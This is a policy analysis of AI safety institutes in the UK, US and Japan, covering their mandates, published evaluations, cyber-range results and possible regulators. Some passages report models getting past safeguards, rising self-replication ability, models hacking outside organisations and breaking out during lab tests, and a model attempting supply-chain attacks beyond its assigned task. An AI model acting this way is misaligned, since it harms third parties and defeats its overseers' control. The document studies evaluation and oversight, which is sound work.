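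Success in preventing harm is at least as hard to measure for AI as it was for oil or aviation. The FAA could count crashes and the MMS spilled barrels, but an AI institute that prevents a biological attack may never know that it did. The institutes also depend on developers for access and knowledge, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. The US and Japanese institutes answer at least partly to ministries that promote industry, as NISA did.

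The conflict is sharpest in the US, where the institute tests the same companies it is supposed to help abroad. A British institute told to promote domestic AI would mostly help companies that build on foreign models, and a frank report on one of those models might even help them choose a better one.

Unlike the three AI institutes, the older agencies had legal powers they could misuse. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, the FAA certified aircraft and the MMS approved wells. When they were lenient with a company, it could put something dangerous into use with the government's permission. An AI institute gives no such permission, so a developer is no freer to release a dangerous model if the institute says nothing about it.

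Carrigan's figures are also less discouraging for a body that doesn't regulate. He tested six other kinds of work, such as research, lending and grants, to see whether agencies that combined them with something else also scored badly. The agencies did clearly worse with only one of the six, services that federal employees provide directly. For research, the estimated effect was close to zero, though the margin of error was about nine points. An institute that combines testing with promotion may resemble these agencies more than the MMS.

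On the other hand, a failure by an institute would be harder to detect. Congressional investigators could show that FAA managers had overruled their experts because certifying an aircraft produces many documents and decisions. If an institute spends its summer testing Chinese models and never gets round to an American one, there may be no decision for investigators to find.

An institute relies mainly on its reports and its reputation. Its tests help to sell domestic AI only if customers trust them, and a mandate to promote that AI gives customers a reason not to. A hospital in Brazil choosing between an American and a Chinese model has little reason to rely on an American institute whose tasks include securing American dominance of AI standards. The institute may have tested both models honestly, but the hospital can't know that. Even an exporter might therefore prefer a tester with no instruction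 to help it.

NIST, which hosts the US institute, is the best counterexample. Its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, yet laboratories all over the world trust its measurements because they can repeat them. If NIST misstated the mass of a reference weight to please an American manufacturer, a German laboratory would notice. NIST's reputation has suffered when outsiders could not check its motives as easily. After press reports in 2013 that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption method in a NIST standard, NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

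If the institute publishes its methods, outsiders can repeat its tests of released models in much the same way, so a promotional mandate need not ruin the tests' credibility. Before deployment, outsiders do not have the model and must rely on the institute's account of what it found.

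## Does the mandate change what an institute tests and publishes?

The mandate seems to affect what an institute publishes more than what it tests. The UK and US institutes both examine unreleased American models for much the same dangers. But every full model evaluation the US institute is known to have published since June 2025 has been of a Chinese model, while the UK institute has reported on American models by name. The Japanese institute has mostly issued guides. Money, staff and politics explain part of the difference.

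### What the UK institute publishes

The UK institute (AISI) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. It used two kinds of hacking test. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

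Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into from start to finish. The 32-step attack on a corporate network takes place on a range called The Last Ones. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

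AISI's test ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The testers also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt. Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap, so an attacker with more money might get further.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It had also reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete The Last Ones (see Digital Watch's summary, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest challenges and Mythos 68.6%. The institute's April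 figure for Mythos was 73%, so the two reports probably used slightly different sets of tasks, and the gap between the models is too small to mean much.

Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute built after April, is more realistic than The Last Ones, whose designers planted an attack path and so knew that a solution existed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as a network with stronger security and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The test took it five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The control, the older GPT-5.6 Sol,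 failed every time.

The institute tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so customers using the public versions are unlikely to get the same results. Because all three came from OpenAI, the test cannot rank companies. A cyber range that a model beats every time also can't measure how much further its abilities go, so the testers will soon need a harder one. The National Cyber Security Centre still treated the findings as urgent. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

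AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December of that year, is much broader. The institute pooled two years of tests on more than 30 models to show how abilities and safeguards were changing:

- In hacking, the best models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.
- In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
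- The testers got round the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method for extracting biological weapons advice rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.
- In a survey, about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

Some of these trend estimates were out of date within months. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

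Some of the institute's tests led to fixes. An opinion article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits the institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The author held a fellowship sponsored by Google, one of the companies the institute tests.

### What the US institute publishes

The US institute began much like the British one. In November and December 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model used for comparison solved 35%. The reports named the American models and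 gave their scores and weaknesses, along with the limits of the tests.

The next full evaluation came on 30 September 2025, after the institute received its new name and mandate. The institute evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. Four more evaluations of Chinese models followed.

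| Published | Chinese model | American models used for comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5% on one hacking test; 93.1% against 91.8% on one mathematics test |
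| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the leading US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21.4% against Mythos's 57.2% on a test of exploiting known software flaws |
| July 2026, jointly with the UK | Kimi K3 | The US models most capable at hacking | 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 |

The first report included real security findings that would be useful to, for example, a bank choosing a model to handle customers' emails. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

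Other measures in the report were about competition. The institute found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

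Later reports were more neutral, and some of their findings were unwelcome to American companies. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test, though it trailed on hacking and programming. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. The testers had chosen the benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably better at resisting hijacking than other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The promotional mandate does not seem to have made the institute's measurements dishonest.

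American models appear in all of these reports, mostly as the standard that the Chinese model fails to reach, so their own weaknesses are easy to overlook. In the 2025 DeepSeek report, the American models answered just 8% of malicious requests, but the testers used only one common technique to get that figure. The British testers, who design attacks for a particular model, have broken the safeguards of every American model they have reported on.

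### How many of the 40 evaluations are public?

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, reports that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with frontier developers, before or after a model's release. Some of the models were still unreleased. The total shows that the institute was busy evaluating American models throughout the period when it was publishing on Chinese ones.

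The two joint reports from 2024 appear to be the only full public reports from this group, which would be fewer than one in 20. The evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi are probably not among the 40, because the institute could download those models without an agreement. Even if they are included, only five of the 40 or so were public by early May.

These proportions are rough because the institute has not explained what it counts as one evaluation. The 40 could include several versions of one model or short checks of a single safeguard. Developers have also published some of the findings. In September 2025, the American company OpenAI chose to disclose that the institute's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another weakness to take control of the agent. OpenAI fixed them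 within one business day.

The UK institute also keeps most of its results private. By mid-2026 it had evaluated more than 30 models but had published separate reports on only a few. The UK institute differs in whose models it reported on.

The June 2026 instruction to pause public reports sharpened the contrast. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) six days later. So the pause either did not cover Chinese models or allowed exceptions for them. No comparable report on an American model is known from those months, though the institute was still testing American models.

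### What the Japanese institute has issued instead

The Japanese institute had not published an evaluation of a named frontier model by the end of March 2026. At that point it planned to "start building an evaluation environment" for independent testing and later use it to study how people might misuse frontier models. In July the Cabinet gave it the task of evaluating such models, but it had published no results by early December.

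The institute has done some testing. Besides the trial attack on a prototype system for its red-teaming guide, it took part in joint exercises with other institutes. Reports on the second and third exercises, published in July 2025, covered AI agents as well as models working in different languages. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, for instance by checking whether a test that works in English still works after translation. In January 2026 the institute also joined a red-teaming contest in Singapore and brought Japanese security companies with it.

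Most of the Japan AI Safety Institute's publications are for people who build or use AI systems. Besides the guides and the free evaluation tool, it has produced a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a survey of how well suppliers explain their products to customers, and a map of the activities involved in AI safety. In October 2025 it started a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks. A company can use this material to examine its own chatbot, but the material does not show whether a new American model is unusually good at hacking.

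### The outputs side by side

The US institute has two columns in the table because its published work changed so much.

| | UK | US to June 2025 | US since June 2025 | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, safeguards, some effects on society | Hacking, biology, software and AI development, safeguards | Hacking, biology, safeguards, hijacking of agents; also cost, adoption and Chinese censorship | Data leaks, fairness, security and other faults in finished systems |
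| Whose models | Mostly American; some Chinese | American | American in private; Chinese in public | A prototype, and models in joint exercises |
| Stage | Before and after release | Before and after release | Before release in private; after release in public | Finished systems and released models |
| What it publishes | Reports on named models, trends, methods and test software | Two joint reports on named American models; draft guidance | Five reports on Chinese models (one joint); work on standards | Guides, a free evaluation tool and joint exercise reports |
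| What followed | Repairs by developers; warnings from the cyber security agency | Suggestions to developers | Private repairs; public warnings about Chinese AI | Companies can test their own systems; effect unknown |

### The US institute before and after June 2025

The US institute offers the best evidence on whether the mandate caused these differences. Its published work changed while its parent agency and annual funding stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

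The institute's new publications closely match its new instructions. Lutnick's list of tasks included foreign adoption and international competition. The following month, the White House issued its AI Action Plan, which directed the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to look at censorship in them. The plan called for testing American models in partnership with developers but did not mention publishing the results. The institute's reports on cost, downloads and Communist Party narratives are what one would expect from these instructions, since a body concerned only with safety would have had little reason to compare prices.

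The evidence that the mandate caused American models to disappear from public reports is weaker. The institute had apparently published no full evaluation of an American model since December 2024. President Trump took office the next month, and the new mandate came five months after that. The change of government may therefore have stopped these reports before the mandate did, and the mandate may only have confirmed what officials had already decided. Two reports within a month are also a very short record for judging what the old institute would have done next.

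Chinese models had become more important too. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it quickly became so popular around the world that almost any government tester, whatever its mandate, would have wanted to examine it. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight files, so the institute could test them without promising to keep anything confidential. It usually gets unreleased American models under agreements, and a developer might reasonably object to a public report on a model before its release.

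The UK institute's work helps separate these explanations. It has no promotional mandate, but in 2026 it also published a comparison of open-weight and closed models. The open-weight models included the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. So the rise of Chinese AI is enough to explain why an institute would test Chinese models, but not why it would publish only on them, because the UK institute also wrote about Mythos, GPT-5.5 and the Astra models that year.

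The two institutes also framed similar findings differently, each leading with the conclusion that suited its mandate. In May, the US institute's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. The UK institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests, and warned that this left defenders less time to prepare. The measurements are compatible, since the American figure covered mathematics and science as well as hacking. A lag is good news for American companies trying to stay ahead, but it also means that a hospital's security team will soon face criminals who have the same abilities for free.

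The need for secrecy could also explain part of the difference, such as withholding details of how a model found a particular flaw or not disclosing models that the public does not yet know exist. It is a weaker explanation for withholding test scores. The US institute published Mythos's hacking scores, alongside those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, in its July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, where they would have been just as dangerous as in a report on Mythos itself.

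The 2025 instructions are probably why the institute published on Chinese models so regularly, and they almost certainly determined what it measured in them. They are only one likely reason for its silence about American models. The new mandate did not stop the institute from testing American models and seems to have helped preserve that work. The institute renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect its new directives, and developers continued to give it unreleased models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed.

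### The UK institute before and after February 2025

The British case shows a smaller effect. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute, the government removed bias and discrimination from its work. The institute had published a little on this subject, including a 2024 case study of whether models gave different career advice to people from richer and poorer families. Similar work has not been prominent in its output since then, and the new mandate is the obvious reason.

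Other research on society continued. Ten months after the renaming, the Trends Report covered emotional reliance on AI and political persuasion, neither of which obviously fits a focus on security. It also discussed loss of control at length. The institute's researchers already had projects and expertise in these areas, and Kyle's statement was loose enough to let them continue. They also test whether models keep to their assigned task, which concerns behaviour as much as hacking skill. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which OpenAI's model went beyond its assigned task.

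The renaming is a poor explanation for why hacking is so prominent in the institute's 2026 publications. The institute had tested hacking since 2023, but the early models were bad at it. Two years before the Mythos evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. By 2026 the best could take over a simulated company, and the institute would have reported that under its old name too. The US institute also gave more attention to hacking over the same period, under a different mandate.

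The UK institute named more models after the change. In a May 2024 update it identified five models only by colours, whereas in 2026 it published scores for Mythos and GPT-5.5 within weeks of their release or announcement. Kyle's statement did not call for this. The institute had more experience by then, and the companies had less reason to hide results that they often advertised themselves.

### Money, staff and geography

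The difficulty of an institute's tests depends more on its money and staff than on its mandate. A range like Zero Energy takes engineers months to build and a great deal of computing power to run. The UK institute has far more staff than the other two and a much larger budget than the American one. The US institute assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute and used the British range. It also runs some of its own tests on Inspect, free evaluation software that the UK institute developed. If Congress tripled its budget without changing its mandate, the US institute could probably build its own ranges within a year or two, but it might still not publish the results for American models.

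The mandate and the resources of Japan's institute could each explain why it has published guides. Guides fit the roles its founders gave it, but the institute was also too small to have done much frontier testing even if the Cabinet had asked for it in 2024. Its task has since changed, so the next two years will help show which explanation is better. If the institute gets more specialists and access to models and still publishes only guides, its promotional aims will look like a stronger explanation than they do now.

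Where AI developers are based may matter as much as what an institute's mandate says. The UK has no large competitor to OpenAI, so British officials can publish an alarming report on an OpenAI model without hurting a major domestic developer. American officials who did the same would be criticising a company that employs American voters, lobbies Congress and might lose foreign customers to a Chinese rival. They would face that pressure even without a mandate to promote domestic AI. The UK institute also has a reason for restraint, because an offended developer can withhold its next model, but it has still published frank reports.

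Separating the effects of the promotional mandate from the politics of hosting the industry would require an American institute whose only mandate was evaluation and a government that did not interfere with it. The institute of 2024 was close to that, but it existed for little more than a year and published two full evaluations. Its record is encouraging, though it never had to report that a leading American model could break into a well-defended network.

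The most useful missing evidence is a list of the US institute's 40 or more evaluations, giving each one's date, model and reason for not being published. If it showed that developers had asked for secrecy in most cases, the mandate would matter less than the testing agreements. If it showed that officials had approved reports on Chinese models and held back finished reports on American ones, the promotional mandate would look much worse. The institute could publish most of this list without helping attackers, and could leave out models that are still secret.

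## If the institute does not regulate, who could?

When an institute without legal powers finds a dangerous model, someone else has to decide whether the developer may release it. The decision could fall to a single body that both tests and enforces, as in the EU, or to a separate regulator. Other proposals rely on private auditors, state governments or the courts. These arrangements differ in who tests the model, who makes the decision and where a developer can appeal.

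| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (working) | The office, or experts the Commission appoints | The European Commission | The developer, to the EU's Court of Justice |
| Separate UK regulator (proposed) | The UK institute and the developers | The regulator | The developer, presumably to a tribunal |
| Auditing clearinghouse (proposed) | Accredited private auditors | The developer, unless another law applies | There is no binding decision to appeal |
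| California, New York and Illinois (laws passed) | Developers; also independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | State authorities, through the courts | The developer, in court |
| Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | Private evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to act | Either side, to a higher court |

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and deals with general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of these models starts on 2 August 2026. The office investigates and tests, while the Commission makes the binding decisions.

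*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office would normally use in sequence. It would first demand documents, such as technical records and reports on a model. It could then evaluate the model if the documents leave doubts or if there may be a risk to the EU as a whole (European Commission, *Article 92*). After that, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

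The office's testers can get much better access than the UK institute gets by asking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and any access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't watch what the testers try and train the model to pass.

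A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* contains no lower tier. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals. The court can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, so a developer could also challenge an order to withdraw a model.

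The office's testing capacity is less impressive than its powers. It had more than 140 staff before August, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, the EU announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The office also buys outside expertise, including through a €9.08 million tender for help with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The research organisation FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and will assess frontier models for the office, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

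Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK institute that year. The UK institute had started with more money (£100 million, compared with the office's €46.5 million) and more freedom from civil service procedure. Testers may prefer a research body to a regulator, but the money and the hiring rules could explain the moves equally well.

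The EU also waited longer than the UK for access to Mythos. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, whereas the UK institute had the model in April. The EU's powers had not yet taken effect, so the delay is little evidence of how well they work. It does suggest that a reputation for good testing can get a government access to a model sooner than the prospect of legal powers can.

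Unlike the UK institute, the AI Office has a dual mandate. In a July 2026 recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) described it as responsible both for implementing the AI Act and for "fostering trustworthy AI development across Europe and beyond". The office also invited European developers and investors to a forum on making Europe more competitive in frontier AI (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). It resembles the old nuclear and aviation agencies more than the other AI institutes do, because it has legal powers that it could use too gently. The first two companies it has pursued are both American, so the conflict between its two roles will be easier to judge if it ever has to act against a European developer such as Mistral.

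### The first EU cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. The EU AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026).

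The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers such cases. In the Commission's favour, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. But the developers had meant to keep these tests in the laboratory, and a court would have to decide whether a model that got out by accident was still being tested in the laboratory. If the Commission loses this argument, the AI Office will have little authority before a model's release, which is when the UK and US institutes do much of their most useful work.

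Even if the Commission wins, it may not fine the companies soon. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Christoph notes that when the EU began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. American companies can also complain to Washington. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

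### A separate regulator that uses the institute's science

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the UK to oversee the most advanced AI development.

A conventional rule might require every developer to run a particular hacking test. A principle would instead require each developer to show that it had kept the risk of serious cyberattacks acceptably low, and let it choose the evidence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority works partly this way. One of its principles requires firms to have adequate risk management systems but does not specify what those systems must be. The approach suits AI because tests quickly become outdated as models improve. But it gives officials a lot of discretion, and a new company may find a broad principle harder to follow than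 a checklist.

The regulator would need the institute's science, and methods are the easiest part to share. The institute could publish a test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, along with the score that it would consider concerning. The regulator could then require developers to run the test and report the results. The institute would not have to pass on anything a developer had told it in confidence.

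Results from the institute's own tests are more sensitive. Under the strict limits on sharing information that Ritchie wants, the institute could know that a model was dangerous while the regulator, which could stop it, did not. Parliament could avoid this by requiring the developer to tell the regulator within, say, two days if the institute found a serious danger. The institute would contact the regulator only if the developer missed the deadline.

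If the regulator needed evidence for a tribunal, it could commission a new test under its own powers, perhaps from a separate team at the institute, and leave the research team's notes out of the case. An engineer could then still ask the researchers about odd behaviour in a half-trained model without starting an investigation. The law would have to define a serious danger fairly precisely, because after an accident the regulator would be under pressure to demand everything the institute knew.

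### Accredited auditors

Private firms could do the testing instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers now test their own models or choose the firms that do. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect audit fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not choose a lenient firm.

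The proposal relies on private auditors partly because of two recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation of American Scientists expects such decisions to weaken neutral technical oversight by government. This worry is reasonable, given how the White House has treated the US institute's directors and reports. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who wanted lenient audits could pressure the people who assign the auditors.

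Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, since banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead, but the final law required only a study first, and regulators never adopted the system. The AI version might meet similar resistance. It is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad audit can decline to opt in unless customers, insurers or the law require an audit.

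Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it is less suited to catching a single dangerous model, because a developer may release several models between audits.

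Under either arrangement, someone has to decide who is qualified to audit. The EU AI Office planned a workshop for July 2026 on how independent and skilled outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission. A national institute could also work out these requirements, and would be well placed to check auditors' results by repeating some of their tests.

### State laws

California and New York have legislated, while Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed it partly because it would hold all leading developers to the same standard of openness while exempting smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report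 an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

States can copy each other's laws, so companies lobby over which law becomes the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and urged lawmakers to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois.

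A state can punish a developer for hiding an incident, but it has no equivalent of the US institute's specialists or their links to the intelligence agencies. It would benefit from the institute's findings, but H.R. 9363 would stop the state from using the underlying information to regulate the developer. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, as both the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic propose.

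### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

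The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, made blocking a model much harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

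Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

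Anthropic called the contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The court's role is easier to defend than the rest of the draft. The Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline that summer, and political advisers had shaped the outcome. A judge would at least make the department present evidence. But Congress could require a judge's approval without such a high threshold, or let the department block a model for two weeks while the judge considered the case. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

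Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposals included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power to block training would address dangers that a ban on release misses, such as a model escaping from the developer's own computers.

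Others object that such rules would favour large firms. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The June plan's thresholds exempt start-ups, which weakens the simplest version of this objection, that compliance costs would crush them. The proposed wait would also slow the companies with the strongest models most, helping their rivals catch up.

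A more serious version of this concern is that a company that drafts a law can build it around procedures it already has, which a growing rival would have to adopt on reaching the threshold. The October draft also shows that a bill can be too weak and still favour large firms. A developer that can pay its own evaluator and no longer has to comply with several states' rules benefits even if the law never stops a dangerous model.

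### A failed test four days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, testers find that it gives a biology graduate usable help with making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards do not prevent this. The developer wants to release it anyway and add better safeguards later.

In the EU, the developer or an evaluator it had hired would probably have found the problem, since the AI Office does not routinely test every model before release. If the office learned of the result, it would probably talk to the developer first, and the threat of a fine might delay the launch. If not, the Commission could issue an interim order to keep the model off the market. It would have to show urgency, a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act. The 21 days for a written reply apply to fines, so an order could arrive by Friday. The developer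 could argue that an unreleased model is still research and ask the EU's courts to suspend the order, but the order would apply in the meantime. It would cover only the EU, so the developer could still launch in the US that day.

If Britain had a separate regulator, the institute's researchers might find the problem themselves, provided the developer had lent them the model. They would tell the developer on Monday, and the developer would have until Wednesday to tell the regulator. If Parliament had given it the power, the regulator could delay the release while the institute's second team repeated the test. The developer could appeal to a tribunal, which would examine the new results. Meanwhile, the research team could help the developer repair the safeguards, which may be the quickest way to get the model released safely. The arrangement would fail if the developer foresaw a delay and did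 not lend the model, so the regulator would also need the power to require access.

Under Anthropic's October draft, a private evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, so the report might not arrive until Thursday. The department would then have a day to prepare a case, perhaps with help from the US institute, and take it to a federal court. The developer's lawyers could argue that making the virus would take months, so the danger was not imminent. A judge might grant a temporary order overnight or wait to hear from both sides the following week. If the developer had published the model's weights on Friday, people around the world would by then have copies that no court could recall.
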